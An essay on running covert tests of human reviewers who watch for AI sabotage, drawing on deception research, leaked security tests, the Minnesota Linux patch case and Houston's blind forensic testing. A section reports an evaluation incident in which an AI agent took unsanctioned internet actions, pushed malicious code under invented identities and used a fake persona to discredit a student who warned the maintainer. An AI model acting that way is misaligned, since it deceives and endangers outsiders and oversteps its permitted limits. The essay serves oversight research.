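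A likely explanation is that suspicion matters when it concerns the thing being measured. Someone who thinks the other people in the room are actors has no reason to go along with them, but someone who doubts the stated purpose of a study can still cheat on a coin flip. A reviewer who suspects a transcript is fake is more like the first person. Ortmann and Hertwig also report that the effects of past deception may depend on how similar the old and new experiments are. A lab's second covert test would be almost identical to its first, so the lab can take little reassurance from the null results in studies of coin flips and economic games.

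The effect of a deception also depends on how much people know about it. Ortmann and Hertwig found that participants who had heard only that deception might happen mostly behaved like everyone else, while detailed tip-offs and definite warnings tended to change people's behavior. Finney, whom they cite, suspected that vague warnings have no effect because participants already assume they might be deceived. For a lab, this suggests that a standing notice about occasional tests would contaminate later results less than a colleague's account of a planted item and how they spotted it.

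### When conclusions change

Contamination can change behaviour without misleading researchers. If suspicion makes everybody in an experiment slightly more careful, the difference between two groups may stay about the same. But contamination can also determine whether the groups differ at all. Page and Scheidt tried three times to reproduce the "weapons effect", the finding that people act more aggressively when they can see a weapon. They succeeded only once, with participants who had been in a deception experiment within the previous month. Turner and colleagues later agreed that past deception could bias the results, but in the opposite direction. They argued that attempts to reproduce the effect may have failed because the participants knew about deception.

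This problem affects a lab more than most experimenters, because the lab wants to know how much sabotage gets through, not just whether one group does better than another. Suppose its reviewers miss 30% of planted items in the first year and 20% in the second. They may have become better at catching sabotage or learned to look for the lab's fakes. Comparing two groups of reviewers within the same year is more reliable, since both have heard the same things about last year's test.

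### Participants tell one another

People can learn about a deception without experiencing it themselves. Psychologists call it "crosstalk" when past participants tell future ones about a study. Edlund, Nichols and colleagues (2014), in *The Prevalence and Prevention of Crosstalk*, found it at all five universities they studied. It was more common where students had to take part in more research.

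Edlund, Lange and colleagues (2017) report in *Participant Crosstalk* that estimates of the share of participants who already know about a study when they arrive range from a few per cent to 78%. They also read a week of posts on three forums for people who do paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website many researchers use to find participants. The workers discussed 278 studies that week, and in 87 cases somebody revealed information that could have damaged the study, such as its real hypothesis.

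Asking people to keep quiet seems to help. The 2014 study reduced crosstalk in the laboratory with a simple procedure. In a later survey, 88% of Mechanical Turk workers said they honoured such requests, although people who break a promise may not admit it.

A lab could make the same request for silence, but it would do more harm there. Reviewers should talk to each other about strange transcripts, because one may recognise a pattern another has missed. If staff get used to keeping quiet about suspicious behaviour in case it was a test, the lab will have damaged the safeguard it was trying to measure.

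### Why a lab differs from a university pool

Psychology departments keep one deception from affecting later studies partly by recruiting new people. In a survey of 242 American departments with participant pools, 93% recruited from introductory courses, where students are less likely to have encountered deception in a study before. The Berkeley laboratory keeps two lists of participants and moves people off the list for honest experiments once they have been deceived. An AI lab with ten reviewers has no second group to draw on and can't hire ten new people after every test.

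The tests wouldn't stay secret for long among so few people. Suppose the hypothetical lab plants 50 items over a year, about one a week. Its reviewers catch 70% of them, and the lab tells the truth to anyone who raises the alarm. On average, the first reviewer will find out about the tests after about ten days. After ten weeks, when each reviewer has had one item, about seven of the ten will know firsthand, and the other three may hear about it from them at work. The testing will probably stay covert for only a month or two of the planned year.

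It could instead plant one item for each reviewer in a single week and tell everyone the week after. That would leave little time for word to spread, but it would yield only ten observations. If three reviewers missed their item, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

Staff also have more reason than students to remember a test, because they keep working with the people who ran it. New reviewers will hear about it too, probably without the explanation given in the debriefing.

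Ortmann and Hertwig found no clear evidence that second-hand knowledge of deception affects behaviour, and Barrera and Simpson found no significant effect. But Ortmann and Hertwig also found that few researchers had looked, and they suspected that departments were avoiding the problem by recruiting beginners. A student who reads about an old experiment in a textbook also learns much less than a reviewer whose colleague describes a test item from that week's queue.

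### The guards who had seen the plan

Tests of security staff show how advance knowledge spreads at work. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003, its guards defended the site against four mock attacks. They knew this was an exercise but weren't supposed to know the details. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two of the four. When they won all four, the site manager became suspicious and ordered an inquiry.

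The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General investigated afterward and found, in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), that two participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions. Investigators also heard that the order of the remaining attacks spread through the lower ranks once the first was over. They concluded that the results were "tainted" and unreliable.

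Several current and former guards said that since the mid-1980s, managers had told them which building and wall the mock attackers would target, guards had followed the attackers on their tour of the site, and some guards had installed batteries backwards in the laser equipment that registered hits. The investigators found these witnesses credible but had no documents to confirm their accounts. Two employees accused of involvement denied it.

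The incentives were poor because the guards' employer, a contractor called Wackenhut, helped to plan the tests that its own staff took, and part of its fee depended on the department's view of its performance. The problem recurred in August 2012, when an inspector found a copy of a written test in a patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it, as reported in Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). Many employees had already received the test and the answers.

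The manager at Y-12 noticed the problem only because he had a prediction to compare with the result. A lab can likewise predict that reviewers will do worse in a covert test than in an announced one, because they expect less sabotage. If they do better, the lab should find out who knew about the test before treating the result as a success.

### The warning to 388 airport officials

In April 2006, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began testing security at 14 airports. When they had reached the third, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs passenger screening, sent about 388 of its staff an email headed "Notice of Possible Security Test". The email described one tester's appearance and the testers' methods, including altered boarding passes.

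A senior official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had received it, including four at airports still to be tested. Nobody told the investigators, who could have changed their methods for the remaining 11 airports. These details come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). The office was not a neutral party, because the tests were its own.

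TSA denied that the email had compromised anything. It testified to Congress that the sender knew nothing about the tests and that nobody had meant to tip anyone off (TSA, 2007). The sender told investigators he thought the reports might point to unauthorised testing by outsiders. The inspector general did not believe that TSA had seen a real threat, because nobody had alerted the police or the agency's own intelligence staff. The email also referred openly to government testing.

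Whatever the sender believed, a conscientious person could have sent a very similar message, because other airports should hear about it if strangers with false papers are getting through security. Similarly, a reviewer who asks a group chat, "Has anyone else seen an agent do this?" is doing what the lab should want, but also spoils the test for everyone who reads the message. A lab can't prevent such leaks without discouraging good work, but it can record when the message appeared and exclude later results from its estimate.

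Other airport leaks were deliberate. AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* reports that in San Francisco, officials from TSA and a private security company followed undercover testers on surveillance cameras and warned screeners before they arrived. It also reports that TSA stopped testing several neighbouring airports at about the same time, presumably so that one could not warn the next. A lab whose reviewers all share an office can't use that remedy.

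### One find in 51

A spoiled test wastes money and may give a lab false confidence, but a reviewer who mistakes real sabotage for a test could do far more damage. Suppose the hypothetical lab plants 50 items in a year with one real case of sabotage, and reviewers are equally likely to notice any of the 51. Then the chance that a sabotage they find is real is

1 / (50 + 1) ≈ 2%

Real sabotage makes up about 2% of the sabotage reviewers find, whatever the catch rate, as long as they catch planted and real items equally often. At a 70% catch rate, they find 35 of the 50 planted items and, on average, 0.7 real ones, and 0.7 out of 35.7 is about 2%. If real sabotage is only half as likely to be noticed, because an AI system hides its work better than the testers do, the real share falls to about 1%.

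The planted items barely change the chance that an ordinary, doubtful flag is real. The hypothetical reviewers already raise about 200 false alarms a year, so only about 0.35% of their flags would be real without testing, compared with 0.30% with 50 planted items. Testing matters more for clear cases. A reviewer who found unmistakable sabotage could be almost certain it was real if there were no tests, but with testing, a colleague most likely planted it.

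A reviewer who dismisses every find as another test will be right 50 times out of 51. Each correct dismissal also saves effort, which reinforces the habit until the one occasion when it matters. But if ignoring real sabotage is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, ignoring a find with a 2% chance of being real does about 20 times as much harm, on average, as acting on it.

People have mistaken a real emergency for part of an experiment. During a psychology study that MacCoun and Kerr described in 1987, one participant had an epileptic seizure, and three of the five others said afterwards that they had suspected the experimenter and the victim of staging it. The most suspicious had studied psychology since high school, and another remembered reading about Milgram's obedience experiments. This was one incident with five witnesses, so it can't show how common the mistake is. But a tested reviewer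 would have more reason for suspicion than these students, who knew about deception mainly from their courses, because the reviewer would know that their own employer plants fakes in their queue.

When staff must treat every find as real, reviewers don't have to decide whether a 2% chance of a real problem is worth an interrupted evening, and nobody can blame them for taking a planted item seriously. The rule also makes the test more informative, because without it, a reviewer who notices sabotage but dismisses it as a test would count as having missed it.

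The rule will be easier for reviewers to follow if responding to a suspicious item takes little effort. Once a reviewer has reported an item, someone who knows which items are tests can tell them within minutes whether it was planted. The report has to come first, or reviewers will get used to asking whether something is a test before they act on it.

Telling reviewers quickly that an item was planted also protects the people who act on their reports. If the lab removes planted items as soon as a reviewer reports them, no alarm from the covert test reaches the on-call engineer or the head of security, so they have no reason to wonder whether an alarm is a test. Otherwise, each of them might dismiss a real one. If a reviewer, an engineer and a security chief each independently had a 10% chance of mistaking a real alarm for a test, all three would take it seriously only 73% of the time.

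Even if a rule requires reviewers to report an item, a reviewer might file the report, assume that the item is a test and go home without checking for a reply. The lab should contact the reviewer directly if the item turns out to be real. That message will be useful only if the lab has never said "this is not a test" during a test.

### When expecting a test helps

Being deceived can also make reviewers more vigilant. In the second study by Rahwan and colleagues, people who reported past deception were 13 percentage points more likely to identify the experiment's stated purpose correctly, and they spent 13.4 seconds on the debriefing page, compared with 7.8 for the others. The study compared people with different histories, so deception may not have caused these differences, but people who have been fooled once could plausibly read more carefully afterwards.

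If last year's covert test makes reviewers more alert, they will catch more real sabotage this year, but the lab will learn less about how they perform when they suspect nothing.

How much protection the lab gains depends on whether expecting tests makes reviewers better at distinguishing sabotage from harmless work or only readier to raise the alarm. A reviewer with a sensitivity of d′ = 2 and a criterion of c = 1 catches 50% of sabotage and wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless transcripts. If expecting tests only lowers the criterion to c = 0.5, the reviewer will catch 69% but wrongly flag 6.7%, which means about 440 more false alarms a year in a lab that reads 10,000 transcripts. If there is one real case a year, and missing it is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the higher catch rate is worth only about 190 false alarms, so the lab ends up worse off.

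If the reviewer instead reads more carefully, and their sensitivity rises to 2.5 while their false alarm rate stays at 2.3%, they will also catch 69%. The only drawback this time is the extra reading time. A lab can distinguish the two changes by tracking how often reviewers flag ordinary transcripts. If reviewers catch more planted items without raising more false alarms, they have become better at telling sabotage from harmless work, or at least at recognising the lab's imitations of sabotage.

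Staff can also focus on spotting the test instead of the sabotage, as guards at Y-12 did when they followed the mock attackers around the site. A reviewer might learn who writes the planted transcripts, or notice that they always arrive on a Tuesday. The more reviewers' scores affect their pay or reputation, the more reason they have to look for such clues, which don't help them catch real sabotage by an AI system.

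## Open-source maintainers deceived without consent

A reviewer deceived by their own lab can complain to a manager, hear the truth at a debriefing and look for another job. People outside the lab have none of these protections, yet testers have deceived them too. In two well-documented cases, the targets were maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may read, reuse and propose changes to. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes to accept. In the first case, university researchers set out to deceive them. In the second, AI agents deceived them while a government institute was testing the agents' hacking skills.

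### False names and flawed patches

To propose a change to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, people email a patch to a public mailing list. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used two invented names, one of them "James Bond", to send patches that appeared to fix small bugs but were meant to introduce new flaws. They wanted to show that a malicious contributor could do the same.

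*Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020) describes how the researchers planned to keep the flaws out of Linux. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to use the patch and supply a correct one. They said this had worked and that all three flawed patches had stayed in emails.

Accounts differ on whether maintainers accepted any flawed patch. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers, went through the email threads to find out and published its findings in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021). The board was not neutral, since one member had banned the university, but the emails are public and the university later confirmed the findings.

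Mason and colleagues traced five patches to the false names. According to the researchers, one was an honest fix that they had sent under the wrong name by accident. The other four belonged to the experiment:

| Sent in August 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 August | Maintainers quickly saw that the patch was invalid, and rejected it. It copied an earlier bad patch. |
| 20 August | A maintainer accepted the patch, which turned out to be correct. |
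| 20 August | A reviewer quickly found the error and suggested how to fix it. The sender ignored the advice. |
| 21 August | A maintainer found the error and suggested a better approach. The sender apologised for the bother. |

Maintainers accepted one patch from the experiment, but it contained no flaw. The researchers had tried to make it faulty and failed because they misunderstood that part of the kernel. Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *Revert "crypto"*, removed it the following year because it was submitted under a false name. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) agrees that one of the four patches was valid. It also claims that all four were stopped before passing review, which can't be true of the accepted patch.

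That patch shows a weakness in the safety plan. The researchers asked about it only after a maintainer had accepted it into the kernel's code, and then learned that it was harmless. They had intended it to be harmful, and only their own mistake prevented that. A lab should plant only items that are harmless in themselves, so that nobody's safety depends on the testers stepping in on time.

The experiment also showed very little about how well Linux maintainers catch flaws. They caught three out of three, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as 63%. Most of what Wu and Lu learned about why bad patches get through probably came from another part of their project that required no deception, an analysis of 138 past patches that had introduced bugs.

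### From exemption to ban

Wu and Lu did not consult their university's ethics review board before sending the patches, because they thought they were studying a process, not people. Other researchers objected in November 2020, after the paper's abstract appeared on Twitter. By mid-December the board had decided that the study was not human research in the legal sense and granted an exemption. The patches had been sent four months earlier, so the review came too late to improve the plan or protect any maintainer.

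The dispute resumed in April 2021, when the same group sent new patches of poor quality. Edge (2021), in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, reported that one of these apparently exhausted the patience of Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, who took it for another experiment. The sender denied this. On 20 April Kroah-Hartman told the community to reject everything from the university, and the next day he began withdrawing its earlier contributions. In a statement that Meissner (2021) copied into the mailing-list thread *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, the department's leaders said they had learned the details of the research only that day.

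The university later confirmed the denial, saying that the April patches were unnecessary and poor but sent in good faith. Honest researchers had lost the benefit of the doubt because their own group had deceived the same people eight months earlier. As late as 29 April, Kroah-Hartman still wrote that the university's contributions had been submitted in bad faith. In the discussion under the advisory board's report, the developer Pavel Machek asked whether the kernel developers owed an apology too. Board member Kees Cook conceded only that the wording had been "sub-optimal".

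Three flawed patches led kernel developers to re-examine 435 other contributions linked to the university's researchers. They found 349 correct and marked 39 for removal or repair. Other developers had already corrected 25 more, and the remaining 22 were obsolete, very old or withdrawn. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN counted 85 people whom the advisory board thanked for this work. Even at ten minutes per contribution, the review would have taken more than 70 hours of skilled work.

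The re-examination showed that around 15% of the contributions contained honest mistakes that maintainers had missed when they accepted them. The share of faulty patches that maintainers miss is still unknown, because nobody counted the ones they rejected. Even so, anyone who wanted to know how Linux review fails could have learned more by openly rechecking old patches than by secretly sending new ones.

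The researchers apologised on 24 April in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). It's FOSS reported that Kroah-Hartman replied coolly, pointing to a list of steps the university had to take to regain trust. Two days after the apology, the researchers withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

On 5 May the advisory board recommended that the university have an experienced developer check its patches before it submitted them, and promised a guide for researchers who work with open-source projects. Four days later, Cook (2021) accepted a further apology and thanked the group for its earlier bug fixes in a reply under *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*.

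### The researchers' defence

Wu and Lu were studying a real danger. Open-source projects accept code from strangers and have too few people to check it, and the researchers argued that users have a right to know the risks. To limit the harm, they changed fewer than five lines in each flawed patch and did not name the maintainers who handled it. Lu's group had spent years improving Linux and, by its own count, had found and fixed more than a thousand bugs.

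The researchers admitted that they had wasted maintainers' time and said they could find no better method. In the open letter, they explained that asking for permission would have put maintainers on the lookout for the patches. That is a good reason not to announce the dates, but they could still have sought permission from a few project leaders, or invited maintainers to agree to unannounced tests at some point over the next year.

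Wu and Lu's claim that they were studying a process and not individuals is weaker. A person read each email, and one reviewer tried to teach the sender, who seemed to be a struggling beginner, how to write a better patch. Mason and colleagues call wasting a teacher's effort like this especially hurtful when an educational institution does it. Wu and Lu had also recognised that approving a faulty patch could embarrass a maintainer, so they protected people's identities.

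Some developers thought the outrage was excessive. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader objected to putting a bad patch in the same moral category as medical experiments without consent. The reader's own employer sent staff fake phishing emails without asking each of them, which the reader considered annoying but hardly comparable to drugging them. Another reader replied that someone senior authorises such a test and that employees have normally accepted terms that allow it. Nobody with authority over Linux had authorised the Minnesota experiment.

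The first reader was right that the harm was small. Nobody lost more than some time, dignity and trust. But as the reply pointed out, the researchers didn't get the maintainers' consent, which would have taken only a few emails.

### What developers say they would accept

About six months after the ban, Feitelson invited 2,000 active open-source developers and 151 researchers to fill in a survey on what they thought of the case and of experiments like it (*We do not appreciate being experimented on*, 2021). After reclassifying some respondents, he had answers from 168 developers and 56 researchers.

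Most respondents thought the ban was justified, and nearly all the others thought it only somewhat exaggerated. Only about 13% of researchers and 13% of developers agreed with the review board that this was not human research. Most researchers said it definitely was, while the remaining developers were evenly split between that answer and "hard to tell". Asked to name the worst offence, researchers most often chose the waste of maintainers' time, and developers the risk that buggy code would reach users.

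Respondents mostly accepted researchers analysing their code, asking them about it, or submitting valid fixes to see how long merging took. But they strongly opposed researchers submitting code with a bug to see if anyone would catch it, and many called this criminal if the bug affected security.

Opinion was much more divided on a milder deception, in which researchers tell developers that they are in an experiment but mislead them about its details. Answers were spread almost evenly from no concern to extreme concern. This kind of deception resembles a blinded exercise, although a lab running such an exercise can withhold details without misleading anyone.

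Many researchers and quite a few developers would allow a test of whether maintainers catch buggy code only if those maintainers gave informed consent, even if this made the results less valid. Many developers would instead accept advance permission from the project's leaders. Feitelson recommends getting both, but suggests that leaders might agree to limit what participants are told when the research justifies it.

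Permission from a Linux kernel leader would have prevented much of the trouble caused by the University of Minnesota's test. Someone on the project who knew about the test could have checked that the patches were harmless, kept a list of them and stopped the test if it went wrong. When poor patches from the university arrived in April 2021, that person could have consulted the list before anyone re-examined 435 contributions.

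A project leader can't consent to deception on someone else's behalf. A manager at a lab can at least decide what work employees do in paid hours, but the leader of an open-source project often has no such authority over its volunteers. The leader's permission would count for more if the maintainers had already agreed to a policy that allows tests. Feitelson suggests that projects publish rules for researchers, and those rules could include such a policy.

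The survey is weak evidence of what developers in general think, because only about 9% of the invited developers and 30% of the researchers replied. People who were angry about the Minnesota case were probably more likely to reply, and some left comments such as "We are NOT computers". Feitelson found much the same results in half the sample, which suggests that the sample was large enough, but not that it was representative. He suspects that the full population is more lenient than the respondents.

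A lab that wants to know what its own reviewers would accept should ask them instead of relying on these figures. It should get far more than 9% of them to answer.

### An agent with invented identities

In July 2026 an AI agent deliberately did what Wu and Lu had warned about, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test measured how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, including actions against real people and organisations.

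Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, included at least one of the actions. These runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It had apparently mistaken the project for part of its challenge, according to the technical report quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). The agent researched the project's two maintainers, proposed the change under an invented identity, and wrote to both under false names.

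*Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned a maintainer that the code was malicious. The Mythos 5 agent denied this, then used a second invented identity to vouch for the code and discredit Demir. It publicly thanked this identity for its independent check. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

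AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. The episode was a kind of accidental covert test of human review against deception by a real AI system. The people involved passed, but one success is weak evidence of how often others would.

The actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. Before publishing its account on 4 August, the institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had dealt with. It also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review by METR. Its public post contains no apology or mention of compensation.

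AISI said it would restrict internet access more tightly, require evaluators to justify granting it, and monitor tests as they run. It is also checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route, because in some runs a configuration error had made the task look impossible without going beyond the instructions. The error doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, which also occurred in runs where agents had what they needed. AISI is reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

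### Deception that nobody planned

The two cases differ most in what the testers intended. Wu and Lu wanted maintainers to believe that a faulty patch was a helpful one from a real person, but AISI never told its agents to deceive anyone. Mahon's definition of deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, so by that definition AISI did not deceive the maintainers.

It is less clear whether the agent meant to deceive real people, because AISI can't be sure when, or whether, the agent understood that they were real. The agent planned to delay its second identity's comment so that it would look like independent feedback, which suggests that it was trying to mislead someone, even if it thought that person was part of the exercise. The maintainer had to deal with the same false messages either way.

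The researchers could have asked the Linux maintainers to consent to a test. AISI had no way to get consent from the strangers its agent approached, because nobody knew in advance who they would be. If an evaluator can't identify the people a test might affect, and so can't ask them, it has to keep the agent away from them.

In both cases outsiders bore much of the burden. Kernel developers spent time on sham patches and then on hundreds of genuine ones. In the AISI case, two maintainers had to deal with false messages, and a fake persona publicly contradicted a student who had correctly raised the alarm.

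AISI disclosed its incident a week after discovering it, whereas Wu and Lu did not publicly identify their flawed patches until 27 April 2021, eight months after sending them. They had reported their general findings to the Linux community before submitting the paper, but left out the patches.

An evaluator can be responsible for deception it did not plan if it could have foreseen the risk and had a reasonable way to prevent it. AISI said it had not anticipated behaviour this severe, and that open internet access was common in such tests. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open access and the missing filters, though he had the benefit of hindsight.

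However, the facts AISI reports are enough to make it partly responsible. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to limit what the agents could reach. This was carelessness, which is less serious than deliberate deception, but AISI still owed the maintainers protection, and help when that protection failed.

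AISI's changes limit who can get hurt when a model does something unexpected, but still let it test models for dangerous abilities. Blaming evaluators for such surprises therefore need not discourage this testing or make the public less safe.

Evaluators can also no longer claim to be surprised, because they now know that a similar agent given the same freedom may invent people and lie to strangers. An evaluator who gives an agent that freedom would be knowingly exposing people to deception without their consent, even if they don't want it to happen, which is much closer to what Wu and Lu did.

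### What testers owe to outsiders

A lab that tests only its own staff can still involve outsiders by accident. Suppose an agent writes code for an open-source project, and the lab plants a flaw in the code to see whether an in-house reviewer will notice. If the reviewer misses the flaw, the lab may send the code to the project, where a volunteer would be tested too. Recalling the code in time would depend on the testers' vigilance, as it did in Minnesota. Any rules for covert tests should therefore allow testers to plant flaws only in code that can't leave the lab.

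Outsiders have a stronger claim to this protection than reviewers do. They haven't accepted a job that involves being checked, the lab doesn't pay them, and they may never learn whom to complain to. The lab also knows less about them, so it can't judge how a false message will affect them.

If a test reaches outsiders, the lab should tell them promptly which messages were false and who was responsible. It should also publicly correct any false accusation, since someone in Demir's position may have lost credibility with people who never see a private apology. Several developers in Feitelson's survey thought researchers should compensate maintainers for wasted time, either directly or through a donation to the project, and a lab can easily afford to do so.

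Outsiders should also have a say in whether the lab names them. AISI's disclosure did not identify Demir or the project. The Minnesota researchers asked the maintainers in the email threads for permission before revealing the patches, because the threads would show who had reviewed them. This was considerate, but it made the developers who were urgently checking the university's code wait three days after the apology to learn which patches were fake. The researchers could have given project leaders the list in confidence on the first day, then asked the maintainers for permission to publish it.

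## Consent in advance, ethics review and the law

A lab knows who its reviewers are and can ask for their consent, which AISI couldn't have done with the strangers its agent approached. But a reviewer who learns exactly what will happen can't be surprised by it. Researchers who study people partly solve this by asking participants to agree in advance to being misled, without telling them how.

### Agreeing to be misled

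In *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* (1996), the bioethicist Dave Wendler proposed that researchers tell people about the use of deception before they enrol. He called this "second order consent" and later developed it with Franklin Miller under the name "authorized deception".

Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, applied the idea to experiments that can't work without deception. To separate a drug's effect from the effect of people's expectations, researchers can give some participants the drug and others a placebo, then tell half of each group that they received the other. The results are only valid if participants don't know whether they were told the truth.

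The consent form that Miller and colleagues suggest tells people that the researchers have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study, and that they need to do this to get valid results. It also says that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form accurately describes the main risks and benefits, and that the researchers will explain the deception at the end. It doesn't reveal what the deception is. Another version of the wording, quoted in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, also covers information that researchers have left out, so it better suits a test that relies on withholding information.

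Participants can't judge a deception they don't know about, so they rely on the ethics committee to assure them that it hides no serious risk. They would have very little reason to trust that assurance if it came from the lab team running the test.

Miller and colleagues don't think debriefing can replace this agreement. In their view, debriefing may reduce the harm but doesn't cancel the disrespect, just as compensation doesn't cancel negligence. Someone who objects to being deceived can refuse only if they know about the deception beforehand. For the same reason, the warning shouldn't be too vague. In one drug experiment, the form said that some information "may be inaccurate", although the researchers knew they would lie to some of the participants. Miller and colleagues call this at best an understatement. A lab that has already scheduled 50 planted items shouldn't tell its reviewers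 that it "may" test them.

A lab might adapt the form like this:

"Over the next year, some transcripts in your queue will be imitations made by our testing team. We won't say which ones or when they will arrive. If you report one, we will tell you the truth within minutes. Somebody outside the company has checked the plan and found no other risk you would want to know about. You can say no, and your manager won't find out."

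The last sentence is the hardest to honour. A reviewer who refuses has to keep the same pay, assignments and prospects as everyone else.

### Does the warning change the results?

Advance consent to being deceived defeats its purpose if it changes how people behave. Miller and colleagues describe two experiments that tested for such a change, and neither found one.

In 1974 Holmes and Bennett falsely told psychology students that they would receive between two and eight painful electric shocks at random times after a red light came on. The researchers had warned one group beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception. That group reported as much anxiety as students who had heard no warning, and their pulse and breathing were also similar. However, the warning was about psychology in general, so a student could easily have assumed that this experiment was honest.

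Wiener and Erker ran a closer test in 1986. They gave 68 psychology students transcripts from a rape trial, told some of them the wrong verdict, and asked who was responsible for what had happened. Half the students had signed a form warning that "you may be purposefully misinformed". The warning made no difference to their answers.

With 34 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Miller and colleagues add that psychology students may expect deception even without a warning. Reviewers at a lab that has never tested them don't expect it, so the warning could affect them more, at least at first.

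A warning might also put people off taking part, but in one clinical study, telling patients that researchers were withholding details of its purpose had no substantial effect on how many joined. In *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, an experiment planned for 100 participants, University of Tübingen researchers warned people that they might not be told everything, then misled some of them about whether they were getting the real training or a control.

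Miller and colleagues argue that if a warning about deception did cause many people to refuse, this would cast doubt on deceiving them without one. Only one person interviewed for *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* thought it intrinsically wrong to deceive people in research; that person was a psychiatrist. But the interviewees reached no consensus on any of the methods the interviewers described.

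### Mock cases in Houston

Forensic laboratories have the most relevant experience of telling staff about tests while hiding which items are planted. Accredited laboratories have to test their analysts regularly, but they nearly always do so openly, with samples that look nothing like real evidence. In a 1977 study, laboratories received some samples labelled as tests and others disguised as ordinary work, and they produced more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised ones.

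In 2015 Peter Stout, the head of the Houston Forensic Science Center, introduced a test that Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes as "designed to not look like a test". The centre's quality division invents a case, prepares the evidence and sends it through the police property room with everything else. The division is separate from the sections it tests and reports directly to senior management. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) disclosed the programme in a press release, announcing that analysts in five sections would not know whether they were doing real casework or taking a test.

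Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report results to the end of 2018. The centre submitted 973 mock cases and completed 901 of them, and analysts recognised 51 as tests. Those totals include firearms checks in which analysts knew they were taking part, but the table excludes those checks.

| Section | Submitted | Completed | Recognised |
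|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 396 | 381 | 13 |
| Seized drugs | 291 | 284 | 31 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 120 | 107 | 1 |
| Fingerprint processing | 44 | 34 | 3 |
| Forensic biology | 36 | 16 | 0 |
| Firearms | 26 | 25 | 3 |
| Digital, audio and video | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 932 | 861 | 51 |

Analysts recognised about 6% of the completed mock cases, and 11% of those involving seized drugs. The true figures may be higher, since an analyst who suspected a test could keep quiet about it. Small flaws gave the tests away, such as handwriting that was too neat on a form, or fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody using it would put their hands. One firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that the case was a test, although she had never examined that gun.

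The centre didn't want analysts to hide such discoveries, so it gave them a coffee-shop gift card for a correct guess and charged them $1 for a wrong one. Analysts also had to explain what had made them suspicious, which helped the quality division improve its fakes. Hundl and colleagues admit that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. An AI lab should be wary of copying this reward, because it wants reviewers to look for sabotage, not for signs of a test. The lab could wait until a reviewer has reported an item as sabotage, then ask what gave it away as a test.

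Hundl and colleagues classed every completed case as satisfactory. A run of 861 cases without an error would normally suggest a true error rate below about 0.35%, but "satisfactory" was a broad category. An analyst who found no fingerprints on an object still passed if they had used the right techniques in the right order. In another case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination, so it was never done. The centre responded by adding a third check, which was probably more useful than another pass would have been. When an analyst reported methamphetamine in a test sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, it turned out that the quality division, which ran the tests, had contaminated it.

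*Blind testing in firearms* covers 51 mock firearms cases up to 2021, in which examiners made 570 determinations, none of them unsatisfactory. Charts in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) show that the programme was still running in 2025, with roughly 360 mock cases submitted that year. So unannounced tests can stay useful even when staff have known about them for a decade.

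Houston's experience is less reassuring about what happens when a reviewer finds sabotage. By 2018 the centre was aiming for mock cases to make up about 5% of its work, so an analyst who found cocaine could assume that the case was probably real. At the hypothetical AI lab, mock items make up only 0.5% of the work but about 98% of the sabotage that reviewers find. Finding sabotage could also upset a reviewer for days, whereas finding cocaine is routine for a drug analyst.

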